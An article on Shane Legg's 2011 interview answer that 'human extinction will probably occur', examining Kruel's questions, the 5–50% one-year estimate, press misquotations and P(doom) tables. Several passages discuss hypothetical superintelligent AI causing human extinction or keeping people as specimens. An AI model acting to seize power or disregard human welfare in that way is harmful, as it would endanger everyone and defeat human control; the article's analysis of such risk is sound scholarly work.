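# Shane Legg's 2011 remark that human extinction will probably occur

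## The 2011 interview: who asked, who answered and how

In June 2011 the computer scientist Shane Legg wrote that he thought "human extinction will probably occur" eventually, and that "technology will likely play a part". He was answering one of eight written questions about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) from Alexander Kruel, a member of the internet forum LessWrong, who published the exchange there. Legg had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Legg later became Chief AGI Scientist of what is now Google DeepMind. His career is a large part of why people still quote the remark.

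A few terms recur in the interview and in later writing about it. Human-level AI means a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Legg called "human level" a vague term because he expected any real machine to be better than people at some things and worse at others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can, and the interview uses the two terms more or less interchangeably. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe.

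A superintelligent machine would go further and be far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The idea is older than the term. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set a somewhat lower bar in their 2014 survey of AI researchers, which asked about machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Both definitions appear in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post that collects statements by scientists who took the danger seriously, including Legg.

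### Legg before the interview

Legg grew up in New Zealand and came to the subject through mathematics. His master's thesis at the University of Auckland was on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data so far and gives more weight to simpler ones. He then worked as a software developer, including at Webmind, a startup founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* also lists a data company called Adaptive Intelligence among his employers. In the early 2000s he and Goertzel brought the term "artificial general intelligence" into use, when most of the field thought the topic disreputable.

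Legg did his doctoral research at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Switzerland, where Marcus Hutter supervised him. Hutter had devised a theoretical model called AIXI, which extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. An AIXI agent considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it, because the agent would have to weigh infinitely many hypotheses at every step. It serves as a definition of perfectly intelligent behaviour with unlimited computation.

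Legg had already voiced the worry in the 2011 interview by 2008, when he closed his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, with a warning that Slate Star Codex quotes. He wrote that if anything ever approached "absolute power", a superintelligent machine would come close. The claim follows from his definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, since a machine with enormous intelligence of that kind can bring about an enormous range of outcomes. Legg thought that careful preparation might avert disaster and might also bring "an age of prosperity unlike anything seen before".

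His doctoral work won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small American non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. But he disagreed with its strategy. In a blog post from before DeepMind, Legg wrote that his impression, as an outsider, was that the institute considered AGI too dangerous for anything except a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a provably correct design. He compared this to betting on one hobbled horse and thought it would almost certainly fail. He would have preferred a parent organisation, like a venture capital firm for AGI, that backed several promising teams and dropped those that made no progress.

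He also spoke about the danger in public. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk with the same title as his thesis to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. Two days later Wood (2009) described the last of the talk's 43 slides in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg had called the slide the "Halloween Scenario", and it listed three assumptions about the early 2020s and two conclusions he drew from them. Wood added the word "nightmare", and admitted that it might be unfair to dwell on the climax of such a wide-ranging talk.

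By then Legg had moved to London. After a postdoctoral position in finance in Lugano, he had taken up a fellowship at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where he met Demis Hassabis in 2009. He and Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.

Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of DeepMind when the interview came out. Kruel introduced Legg as a researcher who had worked with Hutter on theoretical models of very intelligent machines, and mentioned the thesis and the prize but not the company. Even in January 2014, when Google was buying DeepMind, a LessWrong thread called *Google may be trying to take over the world* introduced it as Legg's AGI startup. The first readers of the remark therefore took it as the opinion of a theorist with an unusual speciality. Most people now read it as an admission by the founder of a leading AI laboratory,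 but that reading only became possible later.

### Kruel's series

LessWrong is a community blog about human reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, started in 2009. Many of its members already regarded superintelligence as a serious threat. Kruel, who posted there as XiXiDu, was less sure. IIIM's *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from an Icelandic AI institute, describes him as a sceptic and a self-proclaimed transhumanist (someone who wants technology to take people beyond their biological limits). He wanted to find out how academics, rather than his fellow forum members, saw the risk.

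Kruel emailed researchers a list of questions and asked for permission to publish their replies. In his template email, he said that he was not a journalist, represented no publication and had no formal academic position, and that he was conducting "an informal interview" for a community blog.

On 10 June 2011 Kruel publicly posted a draft letter with his questions for Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and asked LessWrong to improve it. Members told him to drop the grovelling apology at the start. They also objected that a passage quoting the Singularity Institute on its own research would bias the answers, and one found the ten references at the end patronising to a man of Minsky's standing. Another thought Kruel's scepticism was influencing the question about self-improvement. It asked only whether a machine could reach "massive superhuman intelligence" within hours or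 days, while people who feared such rapid self-improvement usually allowed for weeks or months. Kruel answered that he had not yet read the main debate on the subject.

The questions that Legg received a few days later reflected some of this advice. The self-improvement question now asked about "hours/days/< 5 years". A question about awareness of the risk asked for the current level "relative to the ideal level", a phrase that a commenter had proposed. The extinction question had also changed. The draft in the thread asked for the probability of "us being wiped out by badly done AI", while the version for Legg asked about "negative/extremely negative consequences" of badly done AI and explained "negative" in a note.

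The interviewer asked eight questions. The first four were when human-level AI would arrive, how likely badly done AI was to have terrible consequences, how fast a human-level machine could improve itself, and whether researchers should learn to make AI provably friendly before building it. The last four were how much money the problem needed, how AI compared with other existential risks, how aware people were of the danger, and which milestone would mean human-level AI was within five years.

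Kruel kept revising the questions after Legg had answered. *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, the series' page on LessWrong's wiki, includes an old note in which he defends the questions as neutral and says he twice asked the forum to refine them and changed them both times. The last version has six questions and limits the one about extinction to 100 years. Legg's extinction question had no time limit, which is one reason his answer is hard to compare with those of people Kruel interviewed later.

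Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the series from 2011 to 2013. Thirty-six people took part. They included Nils Nilsson and Alan Bundy, both senior figures in older styles of AI research. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher, and Michael Littman, who works on machines that learn by trial and error, also took part. A few participants came from outside the field, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. Some of the interviews never appeared on LessWrong. Of the ten posts that did, Legg's has the highest score from readers' votes in Gyrodiot's listing, with 88 points to Schmidhuber's 61.

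These thirty-six answers are a poor measure of academic opinion because they come only from people willing to reply to an unsolicited email about machines destroying humanity. The drafting thread gives some indication of how many were unwilling. It lists eighteen further candidates, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Thomas Metzinger. Neither they nor Minsky appear in the finished series, though it is unclear whether Kruel wrote to all of them. Some LessWrong members worried that the emails looked cranky enough to put researchers off the whole subject.

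The email format was better for recording one man's views, because Legg typed his own answers and no reporter could mishear him or trim a sentence. But the published exchange has no follow-up questions, so nobody pressed him to clarify loose answers, such as the one about extinction.

### The date

The post is timestamped 17 June 2011, 08:58 UTC. One online list of experts' risk estimates dates it 17 May 2011, which must be a mistake, because Kruel was still collecting suggestions for his questions on 10 June and the interview contains wording he took from that discussion. His exchange with the cognitive scientist Stan Franklin appeared on 11 June and the one with Schmidhuber on 15 June.

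### The notation

Four of the eight questions came in two versions, first in plain English and then as a more exact "explanatory remark". Three of those remarks use the notation of conditional probability, in which P(A | B) means the chance that A is true given that B is true. Suppose 20 of every 100 mornings bring dark clouds, and rain follows on 15 of those 20. Then P(rain | dark clouds) is 15/20, or 75%. The chance that a given day has both dark clouds and rain is much lower, 15 in 100, because most days have no dark clouds. Someone can therefore put P(rain | dark clouds) at 75% without estimating how often dark clouds come.

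Kruel wrote his first question as a conditional probability. He wanted the years by which human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived, given no wars, no disasters, and favourable political and economic development. Legg's three years are therefore a forecast for a world in which nothing goes badly wrong first.

Legg made the remark about extinction in answer to a question of the form P(negative consequences | badly done AI), with a note defining "negative" as human extinction. A probability given in answer would not account for how likely anyone is to do AI badly. Someone who answered the same question elsewhere on LessWrong also complained that the phrase "badly done AI" affects the probability, because an AI with no bad consequences would hardly count as badly done.

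The double format confused at least one early reader, who mistook the explanatory remarks for Legg's answers before finding the real answers underneath. Kruel tidied the layout and confirmed in the same thread that Legg had received both versions of each question, so Legg had the conditional form when he wrote his answer about extinction.

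## What the answer says, and what it leaves open

In his second question, Kruel asked Legg for the chance of human extinction from badly done AI and the chance of "extremely negative" consequences, by which Kruel meant that humans suffer. Legg began with "Depends a lot on how you define things", then remarked that humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part.

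He then said there was a big difference between extinction within a year of "something like human level AI" and extinction within a million years. For the one-year case, he wrote that he did not know, gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. In a separate paragraph, he wrote that he thought suffering was quite unlikely if Kruel meant prolonged suffering.

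The remark and the 5–50% range are about different events. The remark has no deadline or number and does not mention AI, so someone who thought AI was harmless but that nuclear weapons will probably wipe out humanity could agree with it.

### A year or a million years

A prediction that something will happen eventually is much more likely to be right than a prediction that it will happen soon. If humanity had a 0.1% risk of extinction in every century (an example figure that nobody in the interview used), its chance of surviving any one century would be 99.9%. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so its chance of surviving all of them would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, which is about 0.000045, or 1 in 22,000. A person who believed this could say without contradiction that extinction was almost certain within a million years and very unlikely this century.

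The calculation depends heavily on the risk staying the same, and there is no obvious reason why it should. If the risk starts at 0.1% per century and halves every 10,000 years, the chance that humanity ever dies out is only about 13%. Settlements on other planets might lower the risk in this way, and new weapons might raise it. Legg gave no reason to think that the risk will not fall fast enough to make extinction unlikely, and his "probably" depends on that.

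Past survival gives some idea of the risk of extinction from natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how high that risk could be, given how long humans have already survived. In their model, the chance of surviving *t* years at a constant annual risk μ is *e*^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be only about 10% at an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, and roughly one in a million at 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the true annual rate is very probably below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

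Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long history might just be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this, and in the simplest of their models the correction raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction is small because, if the risk had been very high, the few lucky survivors would mostly have developed science early and would be looking back on a short history. The argument fails if science always takes some fixed and very long time to appear, but the researchers thought that implausible.

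The example of 0.1% per century works out at 1 in 100,000 a year, which is just below the upper limit from our own species' record but nearly nine times the limit from the genus, 1 in 870,000. Even at 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of extinction over a million years would be about 68%, which would count as "probably". But that rate is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. We can't settle the question from other human species either. Their median span in the fossil record is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps, so another million years would be a long time for a species like ours to survive. But humans have a large population, a wide range and a varied diet, which all tend to protect a species.

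Natural risks alone, then, are not enough to establish the first half of the remark or rule it out. The second half, about technology, has stronger support. The limits cover only dangers that our ancestors also faced, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater, though they admit this is more speculative. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit.

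"Play a part" is also a weak claim. It would cover a natural disease that spread by air travel, or an asteroid strike that one country mistook for a nuclear attack and answered with missiles.

### The first year after human-level AI

The 5–50% range is for a much narrower event, human extinction within a year of human-level AI arriving. Legg wrote "I don't know" just before giving it, so the two numbers are better read as examples of answers he could not rule out than as the ends of a calculated interval. He did not give their midpoint, 27.5%, as an estimate.

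Legg's range is probably wide partly because he didn't know how fast a human-level machine could improve itself, which Kruel asked about next. Legg suspected that the people who understood the machine would scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that it would probably start improving itself after that. He wrote that the speed "could be very fast, could be impossible", since even theoretically optimal algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns in intelligence from extra computing power. He concluded, "We just don't know".

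This matters because a machine only as capable as a person would have trouble killing everyone. To cause extinction within the year, it would normally have to become superintelligent within the year too. Suppose a machine that does so has a 50% chance of causing extinction before the year ends, and a slower one has almost none. The overall risk is then about 5% if the chance of such rapid progress is 10%, and 50% if rapid progress is certain. These inputs are made up, and Legg did not reason this way in the interview, but the example shows how ignorance about speed alone could produce a range as wide as his.

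If progress were slow, the danger would also fall outside the one-year window. The 5–50% range would not include an AI that wiped people out five years after reaching human level, so it is a poor guide to the total risk from AI. Even the start of the year is unclear, because Legg thought "human level" was a vague term and said that a machine's particular strengths made a big difference.

### What "badly done" does to the number

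If Legg kept to Kruel's condition, the 5–50% range leaves out how likely anyone is to build the AI badly. Take 20% as an example of that chance, since Legg gave no figure. Then 5% × 20% is 1% and 50% × 20% is 10%, and the overall risk is 1–10%. (Any chance of extinction from well-made AI would come on top.)

But he may have dropped the condition that the AI is badly done. His own wording describes extinction within a year of human-level AI and does not mention how well anyone had built it. On this reading, 5–50% is already the overall risk once such a machine exists, and multiplying by 20% would discount it twice. If only badly done AI causes extinction, an overall risk of 50% would also require at least a 50% chance that somebody does it badly.

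It is unclear from the interview which reading Legg meant, since the first fits the question better and the second fits his sentence better. Two of his other answers suggest that he took the possibility of bad AI seriously. When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building it, he called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because nobody yet knew how such a machine would work. A commenter objected that researchers could study a range of designs and verify that the range was safe before exploring it, without trying to build anything. Legg also feared that by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, companies or governments might "secretly panic" and begin an arms race.

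A deeper problem with the condition is that "badly done," read strictly, already half assumes the disaster the question asks about. One respondent, Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, complained that a harmless AI would hardly count as badly done.

By the time of Demski's interview, Kruel had added a definition that counted AI as badly done if it could modify itself and nobody could prove it safe. Demski replied that people had arguably already built such programs, with few ill effects. A definition that broad lowers the answer towards zero, just as the strict reading raises it towards 100%. Legg's version of the question did not define "badly done", so he had to choose his own definition, which he did not state.

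### Other answers to the same question

In Kruel's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), which still used the wording of Kruel's draft for Minsky, Schmidhuber put the chance of AI wiping people out at "Low for the next few months." This answer covers only a few months in 2011, so it isn't evidence that he thought the longer-term risk was low. In his next reply, he rated the chance of very rapid self-improvement as high "for the next few decades". He also thought that attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs existed "seem doomed", because once somebody published a working recipe, users would give such machines many conflicting goals.

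Nils Nilsson put the chance of human extinction in the current century at 0.01% and added, "Beyond that, who knows?" Yet he gave a 50% chance that machines would be doing about 80% of human jobs by 2050, and a 90% chance by 2100. Once they could, he thought there was a 90% chance of massive superhuman intelligence within another five years. One LessWrong reader found this combination odd. Another suggested that machines built to automate jobs might have quite limited goals. Either way, Nilsson must have thought that superintelligence would almost never be fatal. Legg's 5% is 500 times Nilsson's figure, even though it covers a single year and Nilsson's covers most of a century.

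Demski broke the question into parts. His main scenario needed an AI that formed its own long-term goals (10%), had no socialisation (10%), found spare computing power on the internet (90%), had a goal that was very bad for people (50%) and faced no equally capable rivals (10%). These rough chances multiply to 0.045%, which he rounded up to 0.1% to allow for other routes to disaster. The version he first posted mistakenly included an extra factor of 0.1, which made the answer ten times smaller until a reader noticed. Demski doubted the method, and wondered whether he had found so many factors that lowered the risk because he had been looking for them.

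The AI researcher Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." He rejected the idea of "human-level" intelligence and said that nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification. Legg's numbers are much higher than Nilsson's, Demski's or Hayes's, but the gaps are hard to measure because the four men used different time spans and at least two definitions of the condition. Legg and Hayes disagree under any wording, though Legg and Schmidhuber may not disagree much.

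### "Number 1 risk for this century"

Later in the interview Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen "a close second", though he said he knew little about pathogens. This ranks the risks without giving their probabilities, so it is a separate claim from the 5–50% range. A danger with a 2% chance would rank first if every other danger had a 1% chance.

Kruel also asked Legg to assume that nobody did anything to reduce the risk, and to say which existential risk would most damage his "personal long-term goals". (The previous question gave surviving the century as an example of such a goal.) Under these conditions, a risk that society is already working hard to contain could rank higher than in an ordinary forecast. Personal goals also differ. Nilsson was more worried about terrorists with nuclear weapons, and Demski named another world war.

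The ranking does add a time span that matters to people now alive. The remark alone is compatible with a safe century, but this answer shows that Legg did not see the danger from AI as confined to the distant future. He also ranked pathogens a close second, so he could have had more than one technology in mind when he wrote that technology would likely play a part.

### Suffering, and whether a machine would keep anyone alive

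Kruel ranked suffering as worse than extinction. Legg thought prolonged suffering was unlikely for two reasons. A superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently", and he did not think anyone would deliberately design such machines to maximise human suffering. Neither reason covers a machine that keeps people alive for its own purposes and is indifferent to their welfare, or a government that uses AI to oppress its citizens. Kruel later dropped suffering from the question, so the series has little to compare with this part of Legg's answer.

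In the comments, one reader liked Legg's answers but disagreed with him about extinction. The reader thought it would take either a very bad mistake or hostile aliens, and that otherwise an AI would preserve some humans because they were useful to it. History has value to most intelligent agents, the reader argued, and humans had set off a major transition in evolution. An AI that expected to meet alien species might also study humans as one of its few clues to what aliens could be like.

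A second commenter asked whether this was still extinction in the usual sense, and whether humanity would count as surviving if a machine stored all the information about people and could simulate them, but mostly chose not to. The first commenter conceded that he was partly talking about the loss of information, but he thought some actual humans would most likely be around as well, as a tiny fraction of one percent of the ecosystem. The second replied that most people would misunderstand the claim, because they take "extinction" to mean that everybody dies.

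The objection gives some reason to doubt the word "extinction", but it offers little reassurance. If a machine kept a few people as specimens, humanity would still have permanently lost control of its future, which would be an existential catastrophe. The objection also doesn't apply to a pathogen or a nuclear war, where no machine chooses whom to spare. And if people are valuable mainly as a source of information, a machine might keep the records instead of the people because that would take fewer resources.

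## How the remark was quoted, 2013 to 2026

The remark reached the general press in January 2014, two and a half years after Kruel published the interview. In October 2013, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat had warned general readers in *Our Final Invention* that AI could drive humanity to extinction, and that this was "not just possible, but likely" unless people began preparing very carefully. He argued that a superintelligent machine could do this without hating anyone, just as farmers plough up the burrows of field mice without hating the mice, and that it might find another use for the molecules in human bodies.

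Barrat warned specifically about AI, and said that careful preparation might prevent the disaster. Legg's remark refers only to "technology" and includes no such condition. In 2014, several journalists nevertheless quoted Legg as if he had made a prediction much like Barrat's.

### The sale of DeepMind

Late that January, news broke that Google was buying DeepMind for a reported $400 million or $500 million. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepMind had pushed for an ethics board to set rules for how Google could use its technology. Google agreed to create one.

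It was unusual for a startup to ask its buyer for an ethics board, and the public knew little about why DeepMind had done so. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to save "humanity from extinction". As professional ethicists, they declined to add to the rumours. Legg was not commenting either, but his 2011 interview was online, and his remark there that human extinction would probably occur seemed to explain the request.

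It was not obvious that such a board would deal with extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reported that its researcher Stuart Armstrong had welcomed Google's decision and had raised the short-term dangers of rapid job losses and mass surveillance. On LessWrong, where people did worry about extinction, one member expected the board to deal with other matters. Members also disagreed about the word "pushed". One thought it suggested that Google was not treating the danger seriously enough, and another replied that it meant only that the idea had come from DeepMind.

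The first writer to connect the interview with the board was a blogger on Harvard University's network, who quoted a different answer from it. *Google & DeepMind*, posted on 28 January 2014, cited Legg's view that awareness of AI risk was "too low" and his fear that companies and governments might panic and start an arms race. This was arguably a better choice than the remark, because a race between large companies bears directly on a large company buying an AI laboratory. The blogger was less careful about Legg's forecasts, and wrote that he expected computers to work like human brains by 2013. A commenter pointed out that 2013 was already over. In the interview, Legg had given 2028 as the year by which human-level AI was as likely as not.

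### The Huffington Post version

Bianca Bosker's article appeared in the Huffington Post the next day. She called the remark an "ominous prediction" that would suit a "ranting survivalist" better than an award-winning computer scientist. She quoted the whole remark and gave its year and Kruel's name. Her next sentence reported that, of all the technologies that could wipe out humanity, Legg had singled out AI as the "number 1 risk for this century". Other writers soon copied her treatment of the remark. Currier (2014), in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*, reposted her opening under its original headline.

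Both quotations are accurate, but they answer different questions, the second and sixth of Kruel's eight. When the remark is read alongside the other quotation, "technology" seems to mean AI and "eventually" seems to mean this century. A reader could easily conclude that Legg expected AI to wipe out humanity before 2100, which he never wrote.

Bosker's opening also left out most of the qualifications to the two answers, including the contrast between one year and a million years and the 5–50% range. "Singled out" is too strong, because Legg had put an engineered pathogen a close second. His answer about rival risks was also based on the question's assumption that nobody did anything to reduce the danger, which matters because the article was about a company setting up a board to reduce it.

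The contrast between a survivalist and an award-winning scientist is weaker than it looks. The only award mentioned in Kruel's introduction came from the Singularity Institute, whose members shared Legg's fear. If Bosker meant that award, it was poor evidence that Legg's worry was out of character.

Bosker's opening left out arguably the most alarming part of Legg's answer, a possible 50% chance, at the upper end of his range, that everyone dies within a year of human-level AI. So she did not simply make him sound more frightening than he was. Perhaps a number that comes after "I don't know" is awkward to put in a news story. But the omissions did make Legg sound surer of himself, and readers could not tell that he had considered a short time span separately and admitted he had no good estimate. Bosker did link to the interview. A LessWrong member who shared her article thought it was in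 the most prominent publication to have linked to the forum so far.

A New York Times blog also linked to the interview, but paraphrased Legg as having noted that technology and AI "could have negative consequences for humanity". That wording is mild enough to describe almost any invention. It is also close to the wording of Kruel's question, perhaps by coincidence. A note in the question defined "negative" as human extinction, but newspaper readers who had not seen the note would not recognize the paraphrase as a grave warning.

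Other sites picked up Bosker's version within days. NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014) kept both quotations and the year but dropped Kruel and LessWrong, so its readers weren't told where to find the full answer. Legg had called AI "my" number one risk for the century in reply to a question about his personal goals, but the New Zealand editors' headline called computers the number one risk to humanity.

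*Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, from the University of Wisconsin's Center for Journalism Ethics, repeated the same pair of quotations and presented Legg's outlook as a possible reason for the ethics board. This is plausible, since Legg had worried about superintelligence since at least his thesis, and Slate Star Codex later described the board as one of the founders' conditions for joining Google. But a belief that humanity will eventually die out is a weak reason to ask for an ethics board now. Legg's fear of a corporate arms race and the 5–50% range would be better reasons.

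The Wisconsin page also indicates that Bosker's article went on to discuss five policies that Barrat had drawn up with advice from AI researchers and hoped Google's board would adopt. The page describes three, which cover when a system may physically harm people, how to limit psychological manipulation and how to stop anyone from gaining too much power. All three would matter even if AI posed no risk of extinction.

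### Business Insider in 2014 and 2017

The remark was quoted again in December 2014, after Demis Hassabis mentioned the ethics board in an interview with MIT Technology Review. In Business Insider India's *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears About The Power* (2014), the reporter wrote that, "worryingly", Legg thought his own team's advances could finish off the human race. The reporter then quoted the remark as proof, followed by the ranking of AI as the "no.1 risk for this century".

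Legg did not say this about his team, and neither he nor Kruel mentioned DeepMind in the interview. The reporter presented an inference as Legg's opinion, presumably reasoning that because Legg thought human-level AI might kill everyone and his company was trying to build it, his company might kill everyone. The inference isn't absurd, since a founder who puts the danger at "maybe 50%" can hardly rule out that his own company's AI would be the cause. But the first evidence the reporter gave for it was the remark, which does not mention AI.

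The article also left out the year. Legg had written the answer two and a half years before Google bought DeepMind, but a reader in December 2014 would have assumed that he had spoken recently, as a Google employee, about work that Google was paying for. A link post with the same headline then repeated the passage on LessWrong, where the remark had first appeared, still without the rest of the answer.

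Business Insider handled the remark much better in January 2017, in a profile of Legg by Sam Shead that NZEDGE republished in condensed form. Shead gave the year of the interview and noted that it took place before Google bought DeepMind. He quoted Kruel's question with its definitions of "negative" and "extremely negative". He also quoted Legg's answer from its opening warning that a lot depends on definitions, and kept the contrast between one year and a million years. Shead also put the remark in a different context, describing Legg as the leader of DeepMind's safety work, which had recently included a "big red button" for switching off misbehaving machines.

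The condensed version ends the quotation just before the 5–50% range. Without that range, the contrast with a million years can sound reassuring, as though Legg meant the distant future. The omitted sentences show that he took the nearer possibility seriously as well.

### Lists of expert opinion

Two lists of statements by worried scientists left the remark out. One was Scott Alexander's 2015 list on Slate Star Codex, which he compiled to answer journalists who claimed that real AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence. He wanted respected researchers with several strong statements on record. For Legg, he used the warning about "absolute power" from Legg's thesis and a different interview, in which Legg expected the risks of advanced AI to "start to become practically important" once machines passed human level.

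These passages suited Alexander's purpose better than the remark, which a sceptical reader could dismiss as a comment on the next million years. The second interview links the danger to AI and to a stage in its development. The thesis also gives a reason for the worry and mentions the possible benefits.

AISafety.info, an educational site run by specialists and volunteers, mentions Legg in half a sentence on its page *Experts are highly concerned*. According to the page, he and Hassabis have both emphasised that existential risks from misaligned AI (roughly, AI with goals its makers did not intend) are serious. The page quotes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI directly, with a footnote for each, but paraphrases Legg and Hassabis without one. It also gives percentages for several other people but none for Legg. The paraphrase conveys little, but it includes no dates or deadlines that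 could mislead readers.

The writers anticipate the objection that AI companies talk about danger to advertise their products, and reply that firms rarely gain by calling their own products harmful. They may have missed useful evidence in Legg's 2011 answer. It appeared on a forum for people interested in human reasoning, in a post that did not name his company, so it is less open to the objection than most later statements by company founders.

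### The P(doom) table

P(doom) is an informal term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler used it in a LessWrong comment in 2009, perhaps for the first time, but few people outside LessWrong and similar communities knew it until 2023, when the release of GPT-4 brought the risks of AI into the news. An online encyclopedia now has a table of well-known people's estimates, maintained by volunteers. As of December 2026, Legg's row gives "c. 5–50%" and the date 23 May 2025.

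The row cites the 2011 interview. Its footnote gives 23 May 2025 as the day an editor retrieved the page, and somebody evidently copied that date into the column for the date of the estimate. As a result, a guess that was then 15 years old looks like the recent opinion of Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. With the right year, it would be the oldest dated figure in the table by 11 years. The next oldest is from August 2022, by Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

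The editors kept the range, which the press had ignored, but dropped nearly everything around it. The row omits that Legg was guessing about a single year and that he began with "I don't know". The "c." also makes the figure look like a rough measurement. Karnofsky's "10–90%" could mislead in a similar way, because it describes the estimates he found reasonable, not his own estimate. A note in his row explains this, but Legg's row has no note.

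| Date | Where | What remained of Legg's answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Huffington Post (opening reposted by Currier) | The remark | Joined to "number 1 risk"; no contrast or range |
| 2014 | NZEdge | The remark | As above, and no mention of Kruel or LessWrong |
| December 2014 | Business Insider India | The remark | No year; blame shifted to Legg's own team |
| January 2017 | Business Insider (condensed by NZEDGE) | The remark, the question and the contrast | No range in the condensed version |
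| December 2026 | Online P(doom) table | The 5–50% range | No remark or one-year limit; dated 2025 |

Legg's row is an extreme example of a general problem that critics see with P(doom). These critics, including Isaac King in a 2024 LessWrong post, object that the term does not specify what counts as doom, what period the figure covers or what it assumes about the arrival of advanced AI. The table also lists the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 5–50%, the same range as Legg, in an entry dated October 2026. Aaronson was answering a very different question, because his figure covers every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role, without Legg's one-year limit.

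Which outcome an estimate covers matters just as much. The table's main column lists Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, at 50%, which is his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave about 20% for human extinction as a result of building it. That figure is the closer match to Legg's range, which is about extinction alone.

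The time span and conditions in the question can change one person's figure just as much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2040. If it arrives, she thinks there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone within a year and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that it does so later. She could truthfully give any of three figures as her P(doom). Her answer to Legg's version of the question is 20%. Her probability that human-level AI ever kills everyone, given that it arrives, includes the later danger and is 20% + (80% × 20%) = 36%. Her probability that it both arrives by 2040 and kills everyone within a year of arriving is 40% × 20% = 8%.

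Some critics suggest treating the number mainly as a way for people to show that they belong to a group that takes the risk seriously. It is more useful to specify exactly what is being asked before asking for a number. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Both figures fall inside Legg's range, but his guess covered one year rather than 100.

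## What Legg has said since, and how his 2011 forecasts have fared

Legg does not appear to have published another probability of human extinction since 2011, which makes the wrong date in the P(doom) table matter more. In early 2014, soon after the news of the Google sale, a LessWrong member asked him for a follow-up interview. This was probably Kruel, since he had done the original. The first question was whether Legg's opinion of the risks from AGI had changed since 2011. Legg replied that the company was not doing any media at the time and that he could not comment further.

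### Extinction without a number

Legg has been more willing to sign statements. Slate Star Codex notes that he and his co-founders signed a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. The letter called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. It does not mention extinction, so signing it committed him to fairly little.

In May 2023 Legg signed a one-sentence statement that went much further, calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis signed too, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and more than 100 professors of AI. Unlike the 2011 remark, the statement is specifically about AI. But it gives no probability or deadline either, and someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have signed it. Critics objected that some signatories were paying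 for the research they warned about. That objection applies to Legg's company as much as to any other, but it does not show that the risk is small.

Later in 2023 Legg discussed the danger at more length for a profile in TIME. He said he liked to bring up AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. But Legg, who led the company's work on alignment (making powerful AI behave as its makers intend), gave a 70% chance that he and others would solve the problem by 2028.

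Legg also gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Multiplying that by the 30% gives 15%, which is at best the chance of having AGI in 2028 and no solution to alignment. Even this assumes that the two are independent, which they probably aren't, since faster progress, for example, leaves less time for safety research. The 15% is not a new P(doom), because an unsolved problem need not kill everyone, and the calculation leaves out everything after 2028 and every disaster that people cause on purpose.

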